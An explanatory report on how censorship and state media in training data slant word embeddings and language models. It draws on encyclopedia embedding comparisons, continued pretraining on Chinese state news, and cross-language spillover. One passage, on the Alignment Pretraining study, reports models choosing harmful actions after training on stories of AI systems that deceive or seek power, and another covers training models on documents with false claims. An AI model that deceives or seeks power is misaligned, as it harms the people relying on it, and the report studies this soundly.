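When a corpus is flooded with copies of the official account, each word of that account becomes highly predictable from the words before it, so the model can produce long passages of it fluently.

This can happen even if the corpus also contains a better account. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. They trained models on pairs of artificial statements that shared most of their words, with one statement in each pair between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The models sometimes gave the common answer to the rare prompt, and the rate of this error rose with the logarithm of the ratio. Going from 10:1 to 100:1 therefore added as many errors as going from 1:1 to 10:1, so each additional copy of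 a script should matter less than the one before.

Larger models confused similar statements more often, although Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall rare topics better. These results are compatible because a model can recall more about a topic and still confuse similar statements about it. Models are likely to confuse official and critical accounts of an event because both contain the same date, the same place and many of the same names.

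### Text in one language, answers in another

Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese because a model predicts each word from the words before it. The words before a Chinese word are nearly always Chinese, so the model learns what to predict after Chinese text mostly from Chinese documents. A model can learn one account of an event from Chinese text and another from English text, and training doesn't require the two accounts to agree.

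In a language with little competing text, a state can dominate the data with far fewer articles than it would need in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched state media outlets to web data in 114 languages and found that the outlets supply up to 17.8 percent of the data in Uyghur.

Languages aren't completely separate in a model, because it uses the same weights for all of them. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo-7B through its training and found that recall in every language depended mainly on how often a fact appeared in the training text. But the model had also learned some facts from English text and could recall them in languages where they were rare, especially facts involving names.

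*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this kind of transfer by removing all Persian text about certain people and things from a model's continued pretraining. The model could still use what it had learned in English to answer some Persian questions about them, but not most. Its transfer score was 39.9 percent. So English reporting may fill part of the gap that a censor creates in another language. Slant can also spread from one language to another, and experiments with state media have measured how far.

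### Where counting texts is not enough

A model has a limited number of weights, and training uses them where they reduce the loss most. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) studies models trained on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million weights memorized almost none of the biographies when they made up 30 percent of the mixture, but about 80 percent of their facts when they made up 40 percent. When they made up 20 percent, a smaller model learned almost none of their facts even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

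Larger models have lower thresholds, and the test was unusually demanding because the biographies contained so many unrelated facts. Even so, a small amount of uncensored text may have no effect at all, rather than a small, proportional one. Gu and colleagues got better results by including fewer biographies, so that each appeared more often, or by rewriting them more compactly. A developer who wants to fill a gap left by censorship might therefore do better to repeat the main facts many times than to add a large archive that mentions each one once.

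The order of the training text also matters, although the loss formula doesn't account for it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts during pretraining and tracked how probable the model found them. Each exposure made a fact slightly more probable, but the gain faded unless the fact came up again. A script that newspapers reprint throughout the year gets this repetition, unlike a report that survives on one website.

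A document's apparent source could also change how much a model learns from it. Developers usually pretrain on text without labels for its origin, so a model must recognize sources mainly by their style, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) used two random tags, one for statements that agreed with the rest of the training data and one for statements that contradicted it. In later training, the model absorbed new statements more readily if they had the tag previously used for statements that agreed. The effect was small, but it depended on agreement with other training text, so official media might earn similar trust in a heavily censored corpus, where much of the other text agrees with them.

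Slocum and colleagues found that apparent credibility made little difference when they trained models on documents containing false claims. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all gave similar results. It mattered more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly, as coordinated news does. Variety among the documents hardly changed the models' answers to direct questions, but it made them much more likely to apply the claim in other contexts. A hundred copies of one script may therefore teach a model to recite the official line, while a mixture of speeches, textbooks and news stories making the same claim may also influence its answers on related subjects.

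## Word embeddings from a censored and an uncensored encyclopedia

In 2021, Yang and Roberts used the two Chinese encyclopedias to test whether censorship changes the associations software learns from text. They studied word embeddings, which are simpler than language models and easier to inspect. An embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so anyone can calculate whether "democracy" is closer to "stability" or to "chaos". In a language model, the numbers for a word change with the sentence around it.

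### Same software, different text

Yang and Roberts used embeddings that Li, Zhao and colleagues had released with *Analogical Reasoning on Chinese Morphological and Semantic Relations* (2018). Word2Vec, the program that produced them, first gives every word a random vector, here a list of 300 numbers. For each word in the text, it then adjusts the vectors to make the words up to five places away on either side more probable and a few randomly drawn words less probable. After several passes through the text, words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions.

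Li and colleagues used the same settings for every corpus. They also converted the traditional characters common in Taiwan and Hong Kong to the simplified characters used on the mainland, so that a word written in both scripts would count as one word. Apart from some randomness in training, any difference between the embeddings should therefore come from the text.

Baidu Baike supplied 745 million words and Chinese Wikipedia 223 million. Baike therefore had about 3.3 times as much text, although it had 16 times as many entries. It also produced better embeddings by ordinary standards. On analogies about geography, history, nature and people, the Baike vectors were right 33 percent of the time and the Wikipedia vectors 24 percent. Developers would therefore have had a good nonpolitical reason to choose Baike.

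Yang and Roberts made a third embedding from articles that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published between 1947 and 2016. It served as a benchmark for the word associations in openly official text.

### Choosing the words

Yang and Roberts chose ten categories of political words. They expected five to have more negative associations in Baike than in Wikipedia: freedom, democracy, elections, collective action (such as protests and petitions), and people the Party denounces. They expected the other five to have more positive associations in Baike: the Party, social control, surveillance, people the Party praises, and historical events involving the Party, such as the Cultural Revolution.

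The researchers used several words for each category because any one word can give an odd result. For most categories, three native speakers of Chinese agreed on a representative word, such as "election". The researchers then listed the 50 words closest to it in each encyclopedia's embedding. From those 100, they kept synonyms and narrower terms and dropped words that were too specific, such as the name of the Japanese parliament. For historical events and denounced people, they used the names. This procedure left them less freedom to pick words that suited their hypothesis, though they still had to use judgment in deciding which words to keep.

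They compared these target words with two lists of attribute words. The first came from research on Chinese propaganda, which presents China as stable and prosperous and Western democracies as chaotic and declining. The list's positive words are synonyms of stability and prosperity, and its negative words are synonyms of chaos, decline and instability. The second came from a general dictionary of Chinese evaluative words, and they removed the neutral ones. The first list tests whether the target words are associated in the way this propaganda presents them, while the second tests whether they are associated with positive or negative words in general.

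### Making two embeddings comparable

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The angle is measured from the origin, the point where every number is zero, so cosines from two embeddings aren't comparable if one embedding sits further from the origin. For example, two words with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 5 to every number gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), which are just as far apart but have a cosine of 0.98. To prevent this, Yang and Roberts standardized each embedding by subtracting the average over all words from each of the 300 dimensions and dividing by the standard deviation.

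They also kept only words that occurred in both embeddings, which excluded six target words from the comparison of the encyclopedias. This is a limitation for a study of censorship, because a name that censors had removed completely from Baike would have no vector there, and the comparison would leave it out.

### The score, the effect size and the permutation test

Let t be a target word, A the positive attribute words and B the negative ones. The association score is:

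s(t, A, B) = mean cosine of t with the words in A − mean cosine of t with the words in B

A positive score means that the target word is closer to the positive words. The cosines below are invented to show the calculation.

| "Freedom" in | stability | prosperity | chaos | decline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 |
| Baike | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.00 |

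The effect size compares the scores of a whole category:

effect size = (mean score in Baike − mean score in Wikipedia) ÷ standard deviation of all the scores

Suppose the category has two more words, which score 0.10 and 0.05 in Wikipedia and 0.05 and −0.05 in Baike. The mean score is then 0.10 in Wikipedia and 0 in Baike, and the standard deviation of all six scores is about 0.07. The effect size is about −1.4, and the minus sign means Baike is more negative. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With this formula, the effect size always lies between −2 and 2, because a wider gap between the encyclopedias also increases the standard deviation.

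A permutation test then randomly reassigns the scores to the two encyclopedias to estimate how often chance would produce a gap at least as extreme as the real one. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six scores to each encyclopedia. In 2 of them, Baike's mean is as low as the real one, so the p-value is 0.10. Even consistent results from three words can't establish much.

### What the embeddings associate with freedom and the Party

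On the propaganda list, freedom had an effect size of −0.62 and collective action −0.66, so both were closer to chaos and decline in Baike than in Wikipedia. The Communist Party had an effect size of +1.05, a large shift toward stability and prosperity.

The results for general evaluative words were less consistent. The effect size for freedom was +0.06, so the encyclopedias barely differed. For denounced people it was +0.50, which means that Baike associated them with more positive words than Wikipedia did, the opposite of the prediction.

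Seven of the ten categories reached a p-value of 0.05 or less on each list. If the encyclopedias didn't differ, about one of the 20 tests would be expected to reach that threshold by chance, and 14 did. That is far too many to dismiss, but the individual p-values are probably too small. The test treats the words in a category as independent evidence, although the researchers chose most of them because they were close together in the embeddings. If "election" moves toward "chaos", its near neighbors will tend to move with it. The researchers also had only one embedding for each encyclopedia, so the test can't measure how much the scores would change if they trained Word2Vec again on the same text.

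The two results for freedom suggest that the Baike embeddings associate freedom with disorder rather than with bad things in general. This narrower association is closer to what the propaganda research describes. An evaluation that used only a general dictionary of good and bad words would have missed it.

The table below gives the effect sizes when the *People's Daily* replaces Baike in the comparison with Wikipedia. Positive numbers mean the newspaper is more positive than Wikipedia, and an asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or less.

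| Category | Propaganda words | Evaluative words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.29 | −0.51* |
| Democracy | −0.40 | −0.97* |
| Elections | −0.43* | −0.91* |
| Collective action | −0.81* | −0.10 |
| Denounced people | +0.44 | −0.06 |
| Social control | +0.82* | +0.58* |
| Surveillance | +0.31 | +0.84* |
| Communist Party | +1.39* | +1.22* |
| Historical events | +0.29 | +0.22* |
| Praised people | +1.51* | +1.29* |

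For the Party and for collective action, Baike falls between Wikipedia and the *People's Daily* on the propaganda list, as one would expect of an encyclopedia whose editors must cite state media on sensitive subjects. For freedom, however, Baike is further from Wikipedia than the newspaper is on the propaganda list, and only the newspaper differs much from Wikipedia on the evaluative list. So Baike's associations aren't simply a weaker version of the newspaper's. The newspaper's archive also covers seven decades, and much of it comes from campaigns that ended long before Baike existed.

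### Too little text about dissidents

The predictions failed most clearly for the people whom the Party denounces. They were predicted to be closer to negative words in the two official or censored sources than in Wikipedia. Each source was compared with Wikipedia using two word lists, and only one of the four comparisons, Baike with the propaganda words, gave a significant result.

Yang and Roberts think censorship itself explains this, because Baike and the *People's Daily* contain too little about dissidents for Word2Vec to form strong associations with their names. To check, they used Google to count the pages on each encyclopedia that linked to each of 18 denounced people. Chinese Wikipedia had more such pages for two thirds of them, despite being the smaller site.

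This is good evidence that Baike's coverage is thin. If both encyclopedias devoted the same share of their pages to these people, Baike should have had the higher count for nearly all of them. It is weaker evidence that thin coverage caused the odd scores, because search engines only estimate page counts, and the researchers counted pages on the live sites, not in the text Li and colleagues used for training. A more direct check would divide the 18 people into those Baike covers well and those it hardly mentions. If the explanation is right, the first group should show the predicted negative associations and the second should score close to zero.

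A gap in Baike could also explain why the effect went in the wrong direction. An uncensored biography of a dissident is likely to contain negative words such as "arrest", "prison" and perhaps "torture". If Wikipedia includes these details and Baike includes almost nothing, the name's score will be negative in Wikipedia and near zero in Baike. The formula then gives a positive effect size, as if Baike described the dissident more favorably. This explanation is a conjecture, but it shows that association scores are a poor way to detect deletion, even though they can detect a slant in the text that remains.

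The comparison may also leave out the most thoroughly censored names. The settings in Li and colleagues' paper exclude words that occur fewer than 50 times. If the released embeddings use the same settings, every dissident in the comparison occurred at least 50 times in Baike.

### Classifying news headlines

A shifted association matters more if it changes what a working program does. When Yang and Roberts wrote, developers commonly used ready-made embeddings as the first layer of other software because this reduced the training data needed. The researchers therefore built programs that label news headlines as positive or negative, as real systems do to recommend articles or predict share prices.

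They took 5,000 random headlines from TNEWS, a standard Chinese dataset, and had 4,984 left after removing duplicates. They labeled 1,861 as positive, 781 as negative and 2,342 as neutral. For the test, they searched Google News in July and August 2020 for up to 100 headlines containing each of 182 target words. After removing duplicates, they had 12,628 headlines, which they labeled by the same rules.

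They represented each headline by the average of its words' vectors from one of the three embeddings. They then trained three kinds of classifier on each version: naive Bayes, a simple statistical method; a support vector machine, which looks for the best boundary between the two groups; and TextCNN, a small neural network. Every version used the same headlines and human labels, so only the embedding differed. The main results leave out neutral headlines, which were harder to classify.

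The choice of encyclopedia hardly affected overall accuracy. The two versions of the neural network scored 82.84 and 81.60 percent, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen no sign of a political difference.

But the versions made different mistakes. Yang and Roberts print four headlines that the naive Bayes classifiers labeled differently. In one, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hopes that Hong Kong can enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The human and the Wikipedia version labeled it positive, but the Baike version labeled it negative. The Baike version also labeled a headline about "Communist tyranny" and the Korean War positive, while the human and the Wikipedia version labeled it negative. The Baike version was right about a headline on whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture in the West, which it and the human labeled negative and the Wikipedia version labeled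 positive.

To measure the pattern, the researchers subtracted the human label from each classifier's label, then ran a regression comparing the two versions' results on the same headline. The human label is the same for both versions, so it cancels out and the coefficient measures how much the two versions disagree. Only the accuracy figures indicate which version is right.

For headlines about freedom, the coefficient was −0.13 with naive Bayes, −0.06 with the support vector machine and −0.04 with the neural network. If positive labels are coded as 1 and negative ones as 0, −0.13 means that the Baike version labeled 13 fewer out of every 100 headlines as positive.

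The results for all ten categories make it doubtful that better classifiers are less affected by a slanted embedding, or that the problem would disappear in a modern model. The table gives the coefficients from a second version of the experiment, which included neutral headlines. Asterisks again mark p-values of 0.05 or less.

| Category | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
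| Freedom | −0.11* | −0.06* | −0.03 |
| Democracy | −0.08* | −0.04* | −0.02 |
| Elections | −0.09* | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Collective action | −0.10* | −0.06* | 0.00 |
| Denounced people | −0.05* | −0.01 | +0.03* |
| Social control | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.03* |
| Surveillance | −0.06* | −0.05* | +0.01 |
| Communist Party | +0.05* | +0.03* | +0.04* |
| Historical events | −0.04* | −0.01 | +0.02* |
| Praised people | +0.08* | +0.07* | +0.08* |

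The slant against democratic ideas shrinks toward zero, but the slant in favor of the Party and the people it praises stays about the same. For surveillance, the two simpler classifiers show a significant slant in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

Part of the shrinkage may come from naive Bayes, which treats each of the 300 numbers in a vector as independent evidence. The numbers are correlated, so naive Bayes can count one small shift many times and exaggerate the result. A more flexible classifier may also learn from the human labels which parts of a vector to ignore.

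That second explanation is little reassurance about language models. The labels in this experiment came from people outside the encyclopedias, so they could correct the slant in the embeddings. A model gets no such labels during pretraining, so nothing from outside the text corrects the slant.

Yang and Roberts nevertheless expected similar differences in BERT and ERNIE, early language models also pretrained on large collections of text. They later argued in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that censorship and propaganda make data more uniform and can influence AI developed in democracies. The headline experiment shows one simple way this influence could occur, because anyone can download an embedding and build it into a product without looking at the text it was trained on.

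### Is censorship the cause?

Besides censorship, the encyclopedias differ in authors, readers, size and editing rules, any of which could affect how often "freedom" appears near "chaos".

The computational linguist Graeme Hirst objected in Brandknew's *A study finds that algorithms learn to associate words with other words* that it is hard to attribute the differences to censorship without studying the two encyclopedias carefully, and that Chinese Wikipedia may itself contain anti-Chinese or openly pro-democracy material. He also thought it unclear how the researchers had analyzed sentiment and whether they had introduced bias in doing so.

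Biased human labels can't by themselves explain why the Baike and Wikipedia classifiers disagree, because every classifier learned from the same labels. Such bias could still distort the accuracy figures.

Corpus size is also an unlikely explanation. A smaller corpus gives noisier vectors, but noise would blur associations in all directions, not systematically move collective action toward chaos and the Party toward prosperity.

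The difference in authors is more serious. An effect size measures only the difference between the two encyclopedias, so −0.62 could mean that Baike's text is hostile to freedom, that Wikipedia's is unusually favorable, or both. The *People's Daily* comparison shows that Baike often leans the same way as official text, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia is neutral. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who cofounded the conference where the paper appeared, told Brandknew that systems trained on Western news might have anti-China biases of their own. He still thought the effect was worth demonstrating.

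Yang and Roberts don't claim that Wikipedia is an unbiased standard. They ask what an unbiased attitude to democracy or surveillance would look like, and the best definition they can offer of an unbiased corpus is one that doesn't exclude certain ideas from the start. They also blame censorship for Chinese Wikipedia's small size and, at least in part, for who writes it. Few mainland writers contribute because the government blocks the site.

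This reply is fair if the question is whether government control of the Chinese internet has changed the data available to developers. It doesn't answer the narrower question of how Baike's associations would change if its present authors could write freely. People in Shanghai and Taipei would probably describe elections differently even without censors, and the comparison includes that difference in the effect it measures.

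Li and colleagues released other embeddings that could narrow the possible explanations, including one trained on text from Zhihu, a mainland question-and-answer site. If freedom is as strongly associated with chaos in Zhihu's text as in Baike's, Baike's editing rules are probably not the main reason. Zhihu is also censored, so the comparison would separate the effect of Baike's rules from that of mainland writing in general, but it wouldn't show what uncensored mainland writing looks like.

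Ruwiki, the edited copy of Russian Wikipedia, offers a better match because both versions began with the same articles. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that Ruwiki's editors had changed the text itself in only 0.96 percent of articles. Embeddings trained on the two versions would probably be almost identical for most words. They might still differ for the names of occupied Ukrainian regions or for the word "war", probably because of the editors' changes.

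### Replications and other countries

The embedding comparison appears to have no published replication. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) cites it as a reason to distrust Chinese training data and concludes that Chinese models are unsuitable for evaluating the values of a society. That conclusion goes well beyond what one pair of encyclopedias can support. Other researchers have since trained a text classifier on the same pair, which extends the idea but doesn't repeat the comparison.

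There also seems to be no comparable study of censored and uncensored text from another country. The closest studies compare political camps. *Embedding-based Qualitative Analysis of Polarization in Turkey* (2019) uses 108 million tweets about the 2018 Turkish elections to compare the words closest to a given name or party among supporters and opponents of President Erdoğan. *Identifying Partisan Slant in News Articles and Twitter during Political Crises* (2017) applies Word2Vec to 600 million words of Russian-language news about the conflict in Ukraine, from outlets on both sides. Both use embeddings to find the political leanings of a text's writers, and neither isolates the effect of a censor. They add some weight to the objection about authors, since groups of writers can differ for reasons other than censorship.

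North Korea would be the most extreme case. In *DPRK-BERT*, Jeon and Akdemir (2021) took a South Korean model that fills in hidden words and continued training it on 27,401 articles from *Rodong Sinmun*, the ruling party's newspaper, because they had too little text to train a model from scratch. Its accuracy on new articles from the newspaper rose from 54 to 82 percent. On ordinary South Korean sentences, its accuracy fell from 51 to 26 percent because the model had lost much of what it had learned before.

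Jeon and Akdemir tested only word prediction, so their results don't show whether the model's political associations changed. A comparison with South Korean text would also be hard to interpret, because word meanings have diverged over 70 years of separation. For example, *dongmu* means "friend" in the South and "revolutionary comrade" in the North. But a different starting corpus can't explain a change in the model's answers, as it could in the encyclopedia comparison, because the model before and after training differs only in the added text. Waight and colleagues used the same approach to measure how Chinese state media affects a model's political answers.

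## Experiments that add state media to a model's training

Existing corpora such as the two encyclopedias differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of censorship. Researchers can come much closer by training copies of one model on different documents and keeping everything else the same.

Waight and colleagues took an existing open model and continued its pretraining on Chinese text. Ideally, they would have changed the training text of a large commercial model and retrained it from scratch, but companies don't disclose how they train their models, and training many models from scratch costs too much.

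### Three sets of Chinese documents

The researchers chose Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. It fits on a single graphics processor but is large enough to write coherent answers. Meta had also trained it on very little Chinese, so its training data probably included almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. If it had already been trained on a lot of this material, adding more might have had little effect.

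The team trained three copies of the model, each on a different set of documents:

- **Scripted news:** articles that the government wrote for newspapers to print.
- **Unscripted news:** other articles from newspapers that the state controls.
- **General web text:** Chinese pages from CulturaX that shared little or no wording with state-coordinated media.

The news came from about a million articles that 46 Chinese newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. For each scripted article, the team looked for an unscripted one from the same year with a similar topic and length. They dropped the 12.7 percent of scripted articles that had no match, which left 41,517 scripted articles and the same number of unscripted ones. They matched the web pages to the scripted articles only by length.

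The unscripted news is a control for the effect of training on Chinese news of any kind. Both sets come from the same controlled press and cover similar topics, so a difference in their effects on the model is more likely to come from the government's scripts. The match is rough, however. Some topics were as broad as "local politics", so scripted articles may still have mentioned national leaders more often.

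### Training and testing the copies

Ordinary pretraining adjusts all of a model's weights. To save computing power, the team used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices, or tables of numbers. For each matrix W, the method learns two much thinner matrices, B and A. Apart from a scaling factor, the model then uses:

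W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. In the main experiment, B would have 5,000 rows and 32 columns, and A would have 32 rows and 5,000 columns. Together, A and B would contain 320,000 numbers, 1.3 percent as many as W. The number 32 is called the "rank". The correction can affect every number in W, but a low rank limits how complicated the correction can be.

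Each copy was trained for 1,000 steps with 64 examples per step, or 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens each. Each set of news had only 41,517 articles, so some articles must have been split into several examples or some examples repeated.

The team saved a version of each copy after every 100 training steps. They then trained every saved version, and the original Llama 2, to answer questions using the same 6,706 sample requests and replies, nearly all in English. This post-training can't explain the differences between the versions, because it was identical for all of them.

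Finally, the team asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, such as whether its legal system is fair and whether Mao Zedong did more good than harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer and chose the one more favorable to China. A version's win rate is the share of questions on which its answer was chosen. If the training had no effect, the win rate would be about 50 percent.

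### More favorable answers about China

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate was almost 80 percent, or about 115 of the 144 questions. Those examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, which is very little by the standards of pretraining. The unscripted news and the web text also made the answers more favorable, but less so.

Waight and colleagues print translated answers to some of the questions. The table summarizes how the original model and the three copies, after training on 64,000 examples, answered two of them.

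| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power | "To a certain extent" |
| General web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, under "a multi-party system" |
| Unscripted news | No, its system is "a hybrid" | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

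Training on either set of news reversed the model's answer about autocracy, but only the scripted news made it call China a democracy. The results were less consistent on elections, where the model trained on unscripted news mentioned several problems and the one trained on web text gave a more favorable answer.

The phrase "multi-party system" resembles the government's own description of Chinese politics as multi-party cooperation led by the Communist Party. Ordinary web pages may therefore pass on official vocabulary even when they don't copy official articles. Another possible reason for the web text's effect is that Chinese speakers write more favorably about China than English speakers do. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

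The change was mostly specific to China. The team also asked about Germany, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and those answers changed much less, so the news had not simply made the model more positive about governments in general.

A win rate measures how often an answer is more favorable, not by how much, so a model that added one mildly favorable adjective to every answer could have a win rate of 100 percent. The team therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own as positive or not. Scripted news again increased the share of positive answers more than the other two sets did.

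The main result changed little when the team reduced the rank of the adapters from 32 to 8. Translating the sample requests and replies into Chinese weakened the effect of all three sets. The team also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and reached the same conclusions.

### Spillover into other languages

The scripted news used to train the copy was all in simplified Chinese. The team then asked the copy the same questions about China in seven other languages or scripts. Its answers became more favorable in traditional Chinese and Japanese and, to a lesser extent, in Korean. Its answers in English shifted less than those in simplified Chinese, and its answers in Vietnamese, Russian and Spanish shifted less than those in traditional Chinese and Japanese.

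Waight and colleagues attribute this pattern to shared tokens. Traditional Chinese shares many characters with simplified Chinese, Japanese shares fewer, and Korean fewer still. When the model learns what tends to follow a Chinese character, it can apply some of that to a Japanese sentence containing the same character.

Vietnamese has borrowed many words from Chinese but spells them in the Latin alphabet, so it shares much less text with Chinese than its vocabulary would suggest. The effect was weaker in Vietnamese, which fits the explanation based on tokens better than one based on related words. But a handful of languages is too few to decide between the two explanations, especially as Llama 2 had learned some of them better than others.

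The spillover also appeared in Llama 3.1. News written for mainland readers could therefore affect the answers a chatbot gives to people in Taiwan and Hong Kong, who use traditional characters, and perhaps to people in Japan.

### How closely the experiment resembles real training

The scripted news was the last text the model was trained on before post-training, and new training can overwrite what a model learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). In a commercial model's training, state media would normally be scattered among other documents, many of which would come later. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the effect of a given number of articles.

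The added text was also far more concentrated than it would be in a normal corpus. One copy was trained only on scripted news during the experiment, whereas less than 2 percent of the Chinese pages in CulturaX closely match state-coordinated media. But CulturaX contains about three million such pages, many more than the experiment used. The results don't show how the effect of a small share of propaganda in a very large corpus compares with that of a short period of training on propaganda alone.

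Using low-rank adapters adds to the uncertainty because the team didn't compare them with training all the weights, though reducing their rank made little difference. The confidence intervals cover only the variation between questions, and another training run with the documents in a different order might give a somewhat different win rate.

Using GPT-4o as the judge is a smaller concern. If it rated too many answers as favorable, the error should affect all three copies, so it wouldn't easily explain why scripted news had the largest effect. GPT-4o could still have mistaken official-sounding language for praise. In a related test of commercial models, the team corrected GPT-4o's judgments using a sample of human ones, and the estimates hardly changed. That makes a large error less likely here too.

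The experiment's main limit for studying censorship is that it tests only flooding: every copy of Llama 2 received additional text, and none had anything removed that the model had already learned. The general web text isn't an uncensored control either, because censors had already removed material from the web it came from. If the team had added uncensored Chinese writing instead, the model might have become less favorable to the government than the original, which would have increased the contrast with scripted news.

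### Partisan text from an uncensored press

Researchers applied this method to American political text before they applied it to state media. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Three corpora came from news and three from Reddit, with one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing corpus from each source.

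The researchers measured the models' political leanings with the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can only fill in missing words, so they had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and another program classified whether the response agreed with the statement.

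Training on left-wing text generally moved the models to the left, and right-wing text moved them to the right. The largest change was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the small changes may reflect the amount of added text and the length of training. A small change can still produce a high win rate if it is consistent, so this is compatible with the result for Chinese news. The models' earlier training may also matter, since RoBERTa had already been trained on a great deal of English, while Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese that could counteract the new articles. Waight and colleagues likewise expect state media to have the most influence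 in languages that are scarce in training text.

The American experiment helps in interpreting the Chinese one because it involved no censorship. A model can acquire a political slant from any one-sided collection of text, whether or not a government produced it. Unlike other sources of one-sided text, a state can make a large part of a language's text one-sided.

The language of a corpus alone is a poor guide to its slant. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares versions of Google's open model Gemma that other developers had trained further for Ukrainian or Russian. The results didn't match the simplest prediction, that the Ukrainian version would support Ukraine's account of history and politics more than Gemma did, and the Russian version less. One suggested reason is that the Russian training text may have included journalism and scholarship that argue against the Kremlin's claims, since Russian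 speakers have disputed them for decades.

This comparison is less controlled, because the developers chose their own training data and methods, but it is a useful warning against treating "Russian text" and "Russian state text" as the same thing. Repeating the Chinese experiment for other countries would require articles of known origin, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* now provides 118 million from state media. Its own experiment supplies such articles to models when they answer questions, which tests the influence of search results rather than training.

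### Removing and adding text from the start

An experiment on what models learn about AI comes closer to the ideal. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens to test whether stories about dangerous AI systems make a model behave like those systems.

For one model, researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including science fiction about evil machines. This removed 9.3 percent of the main pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents to keep the total amount of text the same. They trained two other models on the full corpus plus about 1 percent of invented documents. One model's invented documents described AI systems that deceived people or sought power, and the other's described systems that declined to do so.

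The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful. They had written the invented documents to fit only some of these situations. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Situations like those in the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 45% | 40% |
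| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text and adding text both changed the models' choices. Adding good examples had a larger effect than removing text, although the examples were a much smaller part of the corpus. Adding harmful examples had little effect, and none in unfamiliar situations. This may be because the web already contained many similar stories.

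This gives some support to the idea that a state could influence a model by filling as little as 1 percent of its training corpus. But the comparison overstates how well propaganda would work. The researchers wrote an average of about 2,800 documents for each test situation and choice of action, so the text closely matched the test. A government's newspaper articles would rarely match a user's question so well.

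Tice and colleagues also varied when the invented documents were added during training. Documents added near the end of base-model training changed the models' choices more than a much larger number spread throughout. This is direct evidence for the concern that the Chinese experiment exaggerates the influence of state media by adding it last.

### Models with a known gap in their knowledge

Historical models provide another kind of evidence about missing text. They are trained only on documents from before a certain date, so later events should be absent from their training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

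According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the language model talkie answers that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. Its training text contained little or nothing about the war, so it answered with what seemed likely from older documents, even though no one had taught it to deny the war. A model could be wrong about a thoroughly censored event for the same reason.

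Talkie also has a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, trained on recent web pages. The twin scores higher on knowledge tests, but about half of the gap disappears when the researchers leave out questions that no one could have answered in 1930.

Levine and colleagues think the rest comes from differences in subject matter and from errors in the scanned text. In a separate test, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old documents learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. The twin models' training texts therefore differ in more ways than the one under study, as do the two Chinese encyclopedias.

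Removing a subject completely is also hard. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The current version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through misdated documents, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. A researcher who tried to remove every mention of a political event from a corpus would have a similar problem. For instance, an article about a novelist could mention the event in passing.

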